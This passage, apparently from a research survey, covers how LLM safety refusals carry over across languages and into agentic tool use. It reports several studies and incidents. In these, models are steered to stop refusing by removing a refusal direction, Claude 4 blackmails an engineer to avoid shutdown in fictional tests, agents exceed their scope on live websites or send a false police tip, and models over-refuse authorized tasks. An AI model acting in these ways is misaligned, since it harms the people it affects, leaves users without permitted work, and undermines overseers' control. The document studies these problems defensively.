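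*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. These figures are much weaker evidence. Each language had only 14 prompts, so one response moves a rate by 7 points. The English prompts were blunt, while the others wrapped the request in a cultural or fictional setting, which could lower refusals in any language. The software that counted refusals searched mostly for English phrases, so it could miss a refusal written in Yoruba.

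### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model that answers a harmful request in Yoruba may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. Aziz and colleagues tried to determine which by examining the models' internals.

1. They recorded a model's internal activity $h(x)$ at one layer for harmful and harmless prompts in the ten high-resource languages. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a harmfulness direction $v$. A prompt's harmfulness score is $s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$.
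2. They checked that the direction affects behavior. When they removed it from the activity in high-resource languages, refusal of harmful prompts fell to nearly zero in Qwen2.5 and below 15% in the other two models.
3. They scored prompts in the other languages. In most of them, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.
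4. They compared the levels of the scores. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average than harmful prompts in high-resource ones.
5. They added the direction back in increasing amounts. Refusals in low-resource languages recovered, but took a larger dose than in high-resource languages.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model refuses whenever the score is above 5. Harmful English prompts score about 10, harmful Yoruba prompts about 3, and harmless prompts in both languages about 0. The score separates harmful from harmless Yoruba prompts very well, but the model answers both kinds because both score below 5.

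The third and fourth steps provide most of the support for the argument. The fifth is less informative than it looks, because adding a direction of this kind can also make models refuse harmless prompts. Information that an outside observer can read from the model's activity is also not necessarily information the model uses. The experiments do show that harmfulness leaves some trace in the activity in these languages. In some cases the separation was weaker, and there the model may still need to learn to recognize harm.

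### What a few examples repair

If the scores are merely too low, a correction should be possible without retraining. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier from ten harmfulness directions and chose its threshold for each language. Their method adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activity when the classifier labels a prompt harmful, and removes it when the classifier labels a prompt harmless. The table shows the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

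| Model | Unmodified | Classifier from high-resource data only | With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With the target-language examples, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2% on average, closing about half the gap with high-resource languages. Refusal of harmless prompts rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. The method also worked on harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in Indonesian and related languages, so the gains don't depend on machine translation.

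The middle column applies to a company with no Yoruba data. Reusing what the model knows from other languages helped two models and hurt the third, and the company could not have told from the high-resource data whether it would help or hurt. Calibrating on one low-resource language and testing on another gave similarly mixed results. The classifier for Gemma 2 did almost as well on the other languages as on the one it had examples for, while the classifier for Llama 3.1 did much worse. Results varied a lot from model to model even between Swahili and Yoruba, which belong to the same language family.

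The remaining failures had different causes in the two models. In Gemma 2, 94% were prompts that the classifier mislabeled as harmless. In Qwen2.5, about two thirds were prompts that the classifier correctly labeled harmful but the model answered despite the added direction. A better threshold would fix most of the failures caused by mislabeling, but none of those where the model answered a prompt already labeled harmful.

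### A less hopeful measurement

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and found hardly any connection to the English safety direction. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts, then rewrote them to fit local culture. For each language $\ell$, the researchers took the difference $r_\ell$ between a model's average activity on harmful and on harmless prompts. They then measured how much of the English difference it retains:

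$$\frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

English scores 100%. Of the 12 combinations of language and model in the main results, 11 scored below 10%, with several negative, and Swahili in Llama scored about 27%. The literal and culturally adapted prompts produced very similar activity, so unfamiliar cultural references were probably not the main obstacle.

Part of the disagreement with Aziz and colleagues comes from what the two teams measured. A signal can be much weaker in Twi than in English and still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones well. Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average in both languages, while harmful prompts average 10 in English and 0.8 in Twi. The difference in Twi is only 8% of the difference in English. But if the standard deviation in each Twi group is just 0.4, a random harmful Twi prompt still scores higher than a random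 harmless one 92% of the time.

This can't explain the negative values. Both teams tested Qwen2.5 and Llama models in Swahili and Amharic. For Amharic in Llama, Oppong and colleagues got about −7%, meaning harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones, while Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts scored clearly higher in every language. The remaining differences are in the setup. One team took its direction from English alone and the other from ten languages together. They also used different prompts and different layers (the 16th in one case and, for Llama, the 10th in the other). The choice of languages may matter for Qwen2.5, where removing the ten-language direction reduced refusals more than removing the English one did. In Llama, removing either direction had similar effects, so the layer or the prompts are likelier explanations there.

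Applying both measures to the same prompts, at the same layers and with both directions, would show how much of the conflict is real. Researchers would also need to rule out effects from how language models split text into pieces, called tokens. Models split Amharic into so many tokens that Oppong and colleagues suspect the splitting distorts the models' internal activity before any judgment about harm could occur.

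How much data a company needs depends on whether the harmfulness signal is too faint or missing. A few dozen Yoruba examples might be enough to set a threshold for a faint signal, but the model has to learn a missing one from a larger set. The two teams do agree that models often understand a harmful request in a low-resource language well enough to answer it, and don't refuse.

### How safety training in one language affects another

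Researchers have to control the training data to learn how training on one language affects a model's behavior in another, because observing finished models can't reveal the effect. According to *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), little work has tested it systematically.

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) identified neurons that contribute to refusals in each language and traced connections between them from layer to layer. Some of these connections served both English and another language. When the researchers replaced the activity of these shared connections with its average on harmless prompts, Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers to 92% of the harmful requests in one test set, up from 33%. Disabling the same number of random connections made almost no difference. Before any connections were disabled, the model was also safer in languages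 that shared more of them with English. This is good evidence that refusals in different languages partly depend on the same internal mechanisms, which would explain why they carry over from one language to another.

They then fine-tuned Gemma 2 on safety examples in several languages, leaving out one language at a time and testing on it. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers.

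| Language left out | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| Korean | 10.2% | 1.9% |
| Afrikaans | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| Hungarian | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| Nepali | 13.7% | 2.9% |

So safety training did improve safety in languages it didn't include. The size of the gains is less certain, because elsewhere in the same paper Gemma 2 starts at 20.3% for Bengali on the same benchmark. Gemma 2 was also already the best at refusing in Aziz and colleagues' tests. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), however, two standard methods of fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on multilingual safety data reduced the rate of unsafe answers in Korean but left it at about 95% in Swahili.

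Neither experiment reweighted a fixed set of examples. The gains in the first came from adding new safety data in other languages and updating only the neurons involved in refusals, and the held-out test doesn't separate the effects of the two.

Safety training can also make answers to harmless questions worse. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four large models before and after removing the refusal direction. They asked questions that sound sensitive but are safe to answer, in English and five other languages, and had another model pick the more helpful response. Their "safety cost" is the share of comparisons that the modified version won. Most of the other languages had a higher safety cost than English, and many of those also gained less protection against harmful requests. Outright refusals explained only part of the safety cost, because the unmodified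 models also gave less detailed and less practical answers.

A low safety cost can mean that safety training had little effect in that language, as happened with some languages in Qwen3-32B. Yoon and colleagues saw the same pattern when they controlled the training. They trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, then trained one on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 ordinary multilingual instructions. The safety cost was 57.9% in English but 39.5% to 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai.

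This is close to the company's situation, since the safety data covered one language and the tests covered others. The copy with safety training had also seen fewer non-English instructions, which should have made its answers in those languages worse. Their quality still dropped less than that of its English answers, which suggests that English safety training had much less effect outside English. But the comparison used harmless questions, so it is only indirect evidence about refusals of harmful ones.

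### Group DRO across languages

Researchers have tried group DRO and related methods on several multilingual tasks, treating each language as a group. For translation, each group is a language pair, as in *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021).

Comparing losses between languages can produce bad weights even when all the languages are in the training data. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, trained speech recognizers on sets of languages, mostly six at a time. Group DRO made the error on the worst language higher than ordinary training did in 7 of 14 settings, and it raised the average error in all 14. The usual loss in speech recognition tends to be larger for longer recordings. Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it a large weight although the models transcribed it well. Some languages also have a high loss that training can't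 remove. Gao, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization for Language-Independent Automatic Speech Recognition*, describe the extreme case, in which one language has the highest loss even for a recognizer trained only on that language. DRO's solution is then that recognizer, and the developer might as well discard the other data.

Bartelds and colleagues made two changes. They compared languages on batches with about the same total length of audio, and they slowed the growth of weights that are already large:

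$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp\!\big(\gamma L_g/(q_g+\alpha)\big)}{\sum_{k} q_k \exp\!\big(\gamma L_k/(q_k+\alpha)\big)}$$

Here $L_g$ is the loss of language $g$, $q_g$ is its weight, $\gamma$ is the step size and $\alpha$ is a smoothing constant (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in CVaR). If the company's losses stayed fixed at 0.1 for English, 0.3 for French and 0.9 for Swahili, ordinary group DRO would eventually put all the weight on Swahili. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the new rule settles at 80% for Swahili, 20% for French and none for English. A larger $\alpha$ makes the rule behave like group DRO.

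The modified method lowered the error on the worst language in every setting, by as much as 47.1% in a set where that language was Cantonese. A developer who applied group DRO to refusals might need a similar correction. If a refusal takes more tokens in Swahili than in English and the loss adds up over tokens, the loss will overstate how badly the model does in Swahili. But every language in these tests was also in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on a new one.

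Two other studies did test new languages. *Zero-Shot Dependency Parsing with Worst-Case Aware Automated Curriculum Learning* (de Lhoneux, Zhang and Søgaard, 2022) trained models to identify the grammatical relations between words in 13 languages and tested them on 30 others. Its method adapts the one in *Worst-Case-Aware Curriculum Learning for Zero and Few Shot Transfer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). With a chosen probability, each training step uses the language with the highest loss. Otherwise it picks one at random, favoring those with higher losses.

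With one pretrained model, the method reached 36.4% accuracy on the new languages, compared with 35.2% for the best of three standard ways of sampling languages. With another model, it reached 42.3%, compared with 41.9%. These gains are small but statistically significant. The focus on the worst language doesn't seem to explain them, because always training on that language did about as well as favoring high losses without singling it out. The method consistently helped Breton and Swiss German and always hurt Belarusian. Its effect also depended on the training languages in ways that are hard to predict. When the researchers trained on Romance languages plus one other language, the method gained 1.5 points if that language was Basque and 0.2 if it was Arabic.

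In *Minimax and Neyman-Pearson Meta-Learning for Outlier Languages*, Ponti, Aralikatte and colleagues (2021) trained models to adapt quickly to new languages while minimizing the highest loss among the training languages. They tested the models on identifying parts of speech in 14 new languages and answering questions in 8. Average performance improved modestly, but results for the worst new language were mixed, so minimizing the highest training loss evidently doesn't ensure better performance on the worst language missing from training.

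None of these experiments measures refusals or any other safety behavior. No one appears to have tested whether group DRO on English, French and Swahili safety data would improve refusals in Yoruba. The parsing results suggest group DRO might help a little on average but hurt some languages.

### Two ways to fix Swahili

The harmfulness scores help show why such an improvement can't be guaranteed. In the simplified model, which refuses above a score of 5, harmful Yoruba prompts score 3. Suppose that harmful Swahili prompts score 4, and the company raises the weight on Swahili until the model refuses them. Training could achieve this by lowering the threshold to 2.5, which would make the model refuse the Yoruba prompts too. Or it could change how the network processes Swahili, so that harmful Swahili prompts score 7. The Yoruba prompts would still score 3, and the model would keep answering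 them.

If the two resulting models respond identically to the safety data, no weighting of those data can distinguish them, as proved earlier. The features of different languages overlap in both models, but only one refuses harmful requests in Yoruba.

The company needs Yoruba prompts to find out which model it has, but it doesn't need many to detect a gap as large as the one between high-resource and low-resource languages. With 100 harmful prompts, a measured refusal rate of 44% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The company should also test harmless prompts, because a model that refuses 44% of harmful requests barely distinguishes them from harmless ones if, like Qwen2.5, it also refuses 40% of harmless requests.

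## Safety behavior with new tools and in agentic tasks

Language models often use tools to do things they refuse to help with in chat. Models differ widely in how much of their refusal behavior carries over from chat to tool use. Many actions that look dangerous are authorized, so refusing more often isn't a general remedy.

### From replies to actions

Someone usually has to act on a harmful reply before it does damage, but a payment takes effect as soon as the assistant calls the transfer function. Suppose a bank employee asks the company's assistant to pay a supplier $40,000 from a client's account. The assistant looks up the account, reads the invoice and searches for the client's approval. It should make the transfer only if it finds the approval. The transfer call has the same text with or without approval, so the text alone doesn't show whether the call is harmful.

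Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, describe an agent's situation by its history, which in simplified form consists of the request $x$, the actions $a$ taken so far and the tool results $o$. The probability of reaching a given history is a product over its steps:

$$p(h_t) = p(x)\prod_{s<t} \pi(a_s \mid h_s)\; p(o_s \mid h_s, a_s)$$

Here $\pi(a_s \mid h_s)$ is the probability that the model chooses action $a_s$. If any factor is zero in training, the whole product is zero. So if a company's safety data include no payment tool, they contain no histories with a payment, even when the request is in plain English. Because $\pi$ comes from the model, one unusual choice can also lead an agent into situations that its training lacked.

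The correct behavior often changes as well. The company may have taught its chat assistant to decline every request to move a client's money because the assistant couldn't check for approval. Once it can read the approval records, declining an approved transfer is a mistake.

Long tasks make reweighting harder even inside the support of the training distribution. The importance weight of a history is the product of the density ratios of its steps, so if each of 50 steps is 1.2 times as likely in deployment as in training, the weight is $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100. Small risks also add up over long tasks, so an agent with an independent 1% chance of an unauthorized action at each step will take at least one in about 40% of 50-step tasks.

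### The same request with and without tools

Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts, half of which are harmful requests in finance, health care, education and law. Each request comes in three versions: one for chat, one for a model with tools, and one that adds pressure or a jailbreak (wording meant to get around safety training). Twenty short programs check the tool calls for forbidden actions, such as leaving a required approval field empty. The programs wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of any model's runs on harmless requests.

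The table uses the version with tools and no added pressure. The last column follows from the overall rates that Gupta and colleagues report.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if it refused in chat | Unsafe call, if it didn't refuse in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (14 billion parameters) | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 76% | 23% | 48% |
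| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R (7 billion) | 67% | 10% | 14% |

So refusals partly carried over from chat to tool use. Llama made unsafe calls about half as often on requests it had refused in chat as on the others. For Qwen3, they were only about a sixth less common. Command R had the lowest rates mainly because it rarely used tools. It called one on 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

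Instructions that stressed safety lowered Gemma's rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3%, but Qwen3's only from 63% to 39%.

The prompts for models with tools also named particular tools, so wording and tool access changed together. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, kept the prompts identical. They told Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B not to transfer more than $1,000 at once or split a payment to get around this limit. As a chatbot, Llama never proposed breaking the rules. With a transfer tool, it broke them or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. Mistral's rates ranged from 0% to 76%. The comparison still isn't quite even, because a chatbot that can't make transfers has an easy reason to decline.

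### Restoring the refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause in refusal directions, which they computed from each model's activity on harmful and harmless chat prompts. How strongly a prompt activates a model's refusal direction can serve as a refusal signal.

In four of the five models, all but Llama, the signal was weaker with tools than in chat. In all five, a weak signal predicted unsafe calls. A randomly chosen run with an unsafe call had a weaker signal than a randomly chosen run without one 76% to 86% of the time.

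To test whether the weak signal causes the unsafe calls, they reset its strength in each tool run to the value from the matching chat run and left the rest of the network's activity unchanged. This prevented 13% of unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen3, 34% in Command R and 90% in Gemma. Llama's figure is less certain because the model made unsafe calls on 61% of the prompts in this experiment but 29% in the main one. In most cases where an unsafe call was prevented, the model made no call at all rather than a safer one. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

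The signal therefore affects whether a model acts more than how it acts. This may be because a refusal in chat only has to withhold an answer, while a safe tool call needs the right details, such as a valid approval number. Gupta and colleagues also suggest that refusal may depend on several directions or layers, in which case restoring one number wouldn't be enough. In Qwen3 and Gemma, removing the direction they found made the models refuse harmful chat requests more often, so it can't be a simple switch for refusal.

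Making the signal stronger than it was in chat also reduces tool use on harmless requests. At the highest setting that still gave coherent output, Qwen3's unsafe calls fell from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, and its tool use on harmless requests fell from 66% to 48%.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found even less consistent effects in seven small open models that could fetch web pages. Compared with adding a random direction of the same strength, adding a text-refusal direction cut harmful tool calls by 71 percentage points in Mistral Nemo but raised them by 12 points in Qwen2.5. About a third of the harmful calls came with a written refusal in the same turn.

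A model can also look safe because it rarely uses the tool. Mistral 7B fetched a page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it often answered the others harmfully from memory. In total, it responded harmfully to 67% of the requests.

### Larger models

These are small or older models, and stronger ones might carry their refusals over more reliably. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of February 2026, which newer versions have since replaced. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of runs with harmful requests. The other five, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, did so in 21% to 33%.

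Claude led mostly because it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. All six sometimes refused in writing while making the forbidden call anyway. When instructions encouraged GPT-5.2 to use its tools, 79% of its written refusals came with a forbidden call.

The scoring is strict. In most of its domains, the test treats any call to a tool that opens sensitive records as forbidden, and only the model's final message as its written answer. If a model opened a patient's file and then refused to share its contents, the test would therefore score it as refusing in text but making a forbidden call. Opening the file may breach the patient's privacy, but it is less serious than refusing to make a payment and then making it.

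### Authorized actions that look risky

AgentBoundary, by Yang and colleagues, tests more recent models and also measures whether they do permitted work. Each of its 1,000 task families starts from a harmful task in a simulated environment and has four versions with the same tools and nearly the same workflow.

| | Authorized | Unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| Looks routine | Complete it | Stop |
| Looks risky | Complete it | Stop |

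An agent that judged tasks by appearance would fail in two of these four cells, the one for unauthorized tasks that look routine and the one for authorized tasks that look risky. The next table gives results for those two cells.

| Model | Blocked routine-looking unauthorized actions | Completed risky-looking authorized tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.9% | 40.4% |
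| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.6% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 66.4% | 90.2% |

An agent that refused everything would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second, and GPT-5.5 is fairly close to that. The uncensored version of Qwen3.8, which refuses much less, completed 90.2% of the authorized tasks, so the ordinary version's failures must come mostly from caution, not lack of skill. Kimi K3 blocked as much as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as many authorized tasks, so an agent can block that much without failing as many authorized tasks as GPT-5.5 does.

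If the company put more weight on its chat refusals, its assistant would probably refuse more often. Suppose that the risky-looking requests in its safety data are exactly the unauthorized ones. Then the rules "refuse what looks risky" and "refuse what isn't authorized" give the same answers throughout the data, so no choice of weights favors the authorization rule over the risk rule, which is a proxy for it. To distinguish the two rules, the data would need authorized requests that look risky or unauthorized ones that look routine.

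Yang and colleagues trained a small module that revises an agent's reasoning just before each action, using what the agent has learned so far in the task. Across ten combinations of model and surrounding software, the module raised completion of authorized tasks that looked risky by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and blocking of unauthorized actions that looked routine by an average of 5.4 points. Completion improved in all ten combinations, and blocking held steady or improved in eight.

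The test is limited because a language model simulates the tools' results and automatic judges score each run from 0 to 3, with 2 as the passing score. Human scores were within one point of the judges' in 91% of comparisons for helpfulness and 97% for safety. But one point can separate a pass from a fail, so this agreement is weaker evidence of the judges' reliability than it sounds.

### What chat training carries over

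The safety data for Claude 4 were mostly chat without tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affected Claude's behavior as an agent. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, although the same kind of safety data had been enough for chat.

They considered whether safety training or other training had encouraged such behavior, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety data. Reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks made the behavior rarer, so those tasks evidently weren't rewarding it. Claude also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which suggests that outside its trained role it reverted to acting like the AIs in its pretraining text. This is some of the best evidence that missing safety data can cause harmful actions, but it isn't conclusive.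 The reinforcement learning run used only harmlessness tasks, so it can't rule out that training on coding or other skills contributed.

Kutasov and colleagues next trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in situations that closely resembled the tests. The average rate of misbehavior across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on a much smaller set of chats, in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma and uses no tools, reduced the rate to about 1%. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote those answers to fit its written principles, the rate was 19%.

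The quality of the answers mattered more than how closely the training situations resembled the test. Training on chat data can change a model's behavior in agentic tasks that the data doesn't cover, while training on data similar to those tasks can leave it unchanged.

Nawal and colleagues found a similar carry-over in a pilot experiment on plain refusals. They trained each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers, none of which involved a tool. In three models, the rate of harmful calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, and the models still fetched pages for about 95% or more of harmless requests. A fourth made fewer harmful calls but also fewer harmless ones. The other three either stopped using the tool for harmless requests or produced repetitive, broken calls. Each model was trained only once, so it's unclear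 how much of this variation is due to chance.

Good results in one kind of agentic task also don't guarantee good results in another. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on tests for blackmail and similar misbehavior. But NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a company report that found the model more open to harmful misuse when it operated a computer through the graphical interface. In later simulations, Anthropic found other failures, such as agents altering records or hiding a code change.

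### Incidents on the live internet

Claude has also taken harmful or unwanted actions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds, including exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and bypassing a fee to access data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal.

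On July 18, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to think up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", Anthropic said, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

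Claude's safety training may have had no examples of web forms that reach real people. But the instructions also had a gap, and a model trained on many such examples might have made the same mistake.

More serious incidents are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of a UK AI Security Institute security test in nine of 43 runs. The testers had left internet access on, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic investigated earlier incidents and found that Claude was willing to cause harm to finish a task and tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet. Either tendency could come from gaps in the safety data or from other training that rewarded finishing tasks.

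An incident shows what a model did after one course of training, but not what it would have done with different safety data. DISDE, the method that splits up a drop in performance, couldn't show this either, because it can't compare training and deployment on situations that don't occur in both. To find out, Anthropic would have to train two models that differ only in whether their safety data include such web forms, then compare them on many pages, including some where submitting the form is right and some where it is wrong.

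### Permissions outside the model

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that developers shouldn't rely on training to keep actions safe. An action $a$ is over-privileged if the authority it uses isn't contained in the authority $A$ that the user granted:

$$\text{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A$$

They argue that no training on inputs and outputs can teach the model to respect $A$, because $A$ is missing from the text the model reads. They want developers to give each agent only the authority its task requires, a principle called least privilege. A separate program would check every tool call against that authority before the call runs.

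Unlike reweighting, such a program can cover situations absent from the training data. If it rejects every transfer that lacks a valid approval number, it does so whether the request is in Yoruba or English.

Li and Zhao also point to cases where safety training backfired. One model learned in training to reject malicious instructions hidden in content it reads, but it carried them out 78% of the time when attackers disguised them as routine work, such as a test of the account-deletion feature. Before that training, the model refused the deletion request.

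Their claim that training can't help is too strong, because a developer can put the missing information into the model's input. In AgentBoundary, agents can find evidence of what is permitted as they work, and the added module helped them use it. But having the information isn't enough, since the models that Yu and colleagues tested often broke transfer rules that were in their prompts.

One of those cases shows why an agent still needs judgment within its permissions. A model declined a request in chat to transfer $2,000 because of the $1,000 limit, but when it had the transfer tool, it sent $1,000 twice. A program that checks each transfer against the limit would allow both. The bank could cap the daily total instead, but that would also block a client who owes $1,000 to each of two suppliers. Li and Zhao consider it an open problem how to specify authority for open-ended tasks and how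 an agent should delegate that authority to other agents working for it.

Outside checks also don't necessarily change what a model attempts. When Cartagena and Teixeira blocked forbidden calls, leaks of personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model, but they detected no change in how often the models tried to make such calls. The experiment could have missed a change smaller than about 10 points. In one run, Claude recognized that a prompt was trying to manipulate it, then requested four passwords and keys anyway, reasoning that it would "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The controls blocked the request, but in a system without them, the model would have relied on a check that didn't exist.

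Developers can also use a second model as a check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. It can catch behavior that nobody has written a rule for. But classifiers usually learn from examples, so this one could miss a kind of escape that was missing from its training data.

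## Adding missing situations through data augmentation

Data augmentation adds transformed or synthetic examples to the training data. If the company translates some of its English refusals into Yoruba, Yoruba requests enter the support of the safety data, and the training loss starts to depend on how the assistant answers them.

A transformation turns a training example $(x, y)$ into a new one. Let $P_T$ be the distribution of the new examples and $\lambda$ their share of the enlarged dataset. The company then trains on a mixture, and the expected loss splits the same way:

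$$P_{\text{aug}} = (1-\lambda)\,P + \lambda\,P_T, \qquad R_{\text{aug}}(f) = (1-\lambda)\,R_P(f) + \lambda\,R_{P_T}(f)$$

Augmentation adds to the old support whatever the transformation can produce from it. Translating chats produces no tool calls, so the tool-use row of the company's table stays empty.

Suppose the company translates 1,000 English examples into Yoruba and adds them to its 10,000 existing examples, so that $\lambda$ is 1/11. The two assistants that differed only in Yoruba, with losses of 0.2 and 2, both had a training loss of 0.126 before. With the added examples, the safe one's training loss is 0.133 and the unsafe one's is 0.296, so even ERM selects the safe one.

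The company can also get a guarantee for real Yoruba users, but it needs an assumption. Let $Q_Y$ be the distribution of their requests, paired with the correct responses. If nothing is more than $c$ times as likely under $Q_Y$ as under $P_T$, then

$$R_{Q_Y}(f) \le c\,R_{P_T}(f)$$

because losses are never negative. With $c = 3$, a loss of 0.2 on the translations means a loss of at most 0.6 in use. But if real users make one kind of request that the translations lack, no finite $c$ works and the bound disappears. The same happens if the translated data always pair some request with the wrong response.

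### What to change and what to keep

In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) studied which transformations help a model handle data from new cameras, hospitals and microphones. Generic augmentations, such as cropping or rotating a photograph, vary details that already vary within every training domain. Targeted augmentations vary features that differ between domains but are irrelevant to the task, and preserve features that differ between domains but help with the task.

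For animal photographs, they cut out the animal and pasted it onto a background from another camera, but only from cameras that had also photographed that species. This changes the trees and rocks but keeps the type of habitat, which is a clue to the species. For tissue samples, they randomly varied the color of the stain, which differs between hospitals. For bird calls, they pasted the calls onto other recordings from the same region and varied the result to imitate different microphone settings.

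The table gives results on domains absent from training. The tissue figures are accuracy, and the others are macro F1, which counts rare species as much as common ones.

| Test | ERM | Worst generic augmentation | Best generic augmentation | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, new cameras | 30.2 | 28.4 | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| Tumors, new hospital | 65.2 | 60.9 | 75.3 | 90.5 |
| Bird calls, new microphones | 27.8 | 22.8 | 31.8 | 37.8 |

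Choosing what to keep also made a difference. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera lowered the score from 36.5 to 34.7, and mixing bird calls across regions lowered the bird-call score from 37.8 to 33.7.

They also explain the pattern with a linear model that has unlimited data from each of $D$ training domains. Let $C$ be the extra error, compared with the best possible model, of a model that ignores everything that varies between domains. If $p$ such features exist and $D < p$, ordinary training has an expected extra error of at least

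$$C\left(1 - \frac{D}{p}\right)$$

Generic augmentation has the same lower bound on extra error as ordinary training, because a million cropped photographs from 200 cameras still show only 200 places. Suppose there are 200 domains, 5 of 505 features are useful, and the features vary ten times as much between domains as within them. Ordinary training then has an extra error of at least $0.60\,C$, while targeted augmentation has at most about $0.07\,C$.

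The benefit is smaller when the model starts with better features. Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text, reached 96.0% on the new hospital, and targeted augmentation raised this to 97.1%. On the new cameras, targeted augmentation raised the score from 43.5 to 45.5.

For the company, rewording English requests would be generic augmentation, and translating them would be targeted. Someone still has to judge what the translation should keep. The right answer to a question about legal interest rates may differ between Britain and Nigeria, so a faithful translation of both question and answer could teach the assistant something false. (A developer can also train a model to treat both versions of a request alike, a method that the next section covers.)

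### Refusals in more languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* introduces RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each with a refusal marked as better than a harmful answer. To test what models could learn from it, the researchers took two Llama 3.1 models whose refusal direction had already been removed and trained copies on different sets of languages. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. "Low-resource" here means Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

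| Training languages | Examples | 70B model, high-resource | 70B model, low-resource | 8B model, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.2% | 68.7% | 59.0% |
| English | 2,889 | 1.2% | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 0.6% | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 6.0% |

Training in English alone largely carried over to the other languages, but unevenly. In the larger model it left Slovenian at 19.8%, compared with 1.5% after training on all twelve languages. Some of that difference may be because the twelve-language training had twelve times as many examples. Part of the carry-over may be the model's earlier safety training coming back, since removing one direction doesn't erase everything a model learned about refusing.

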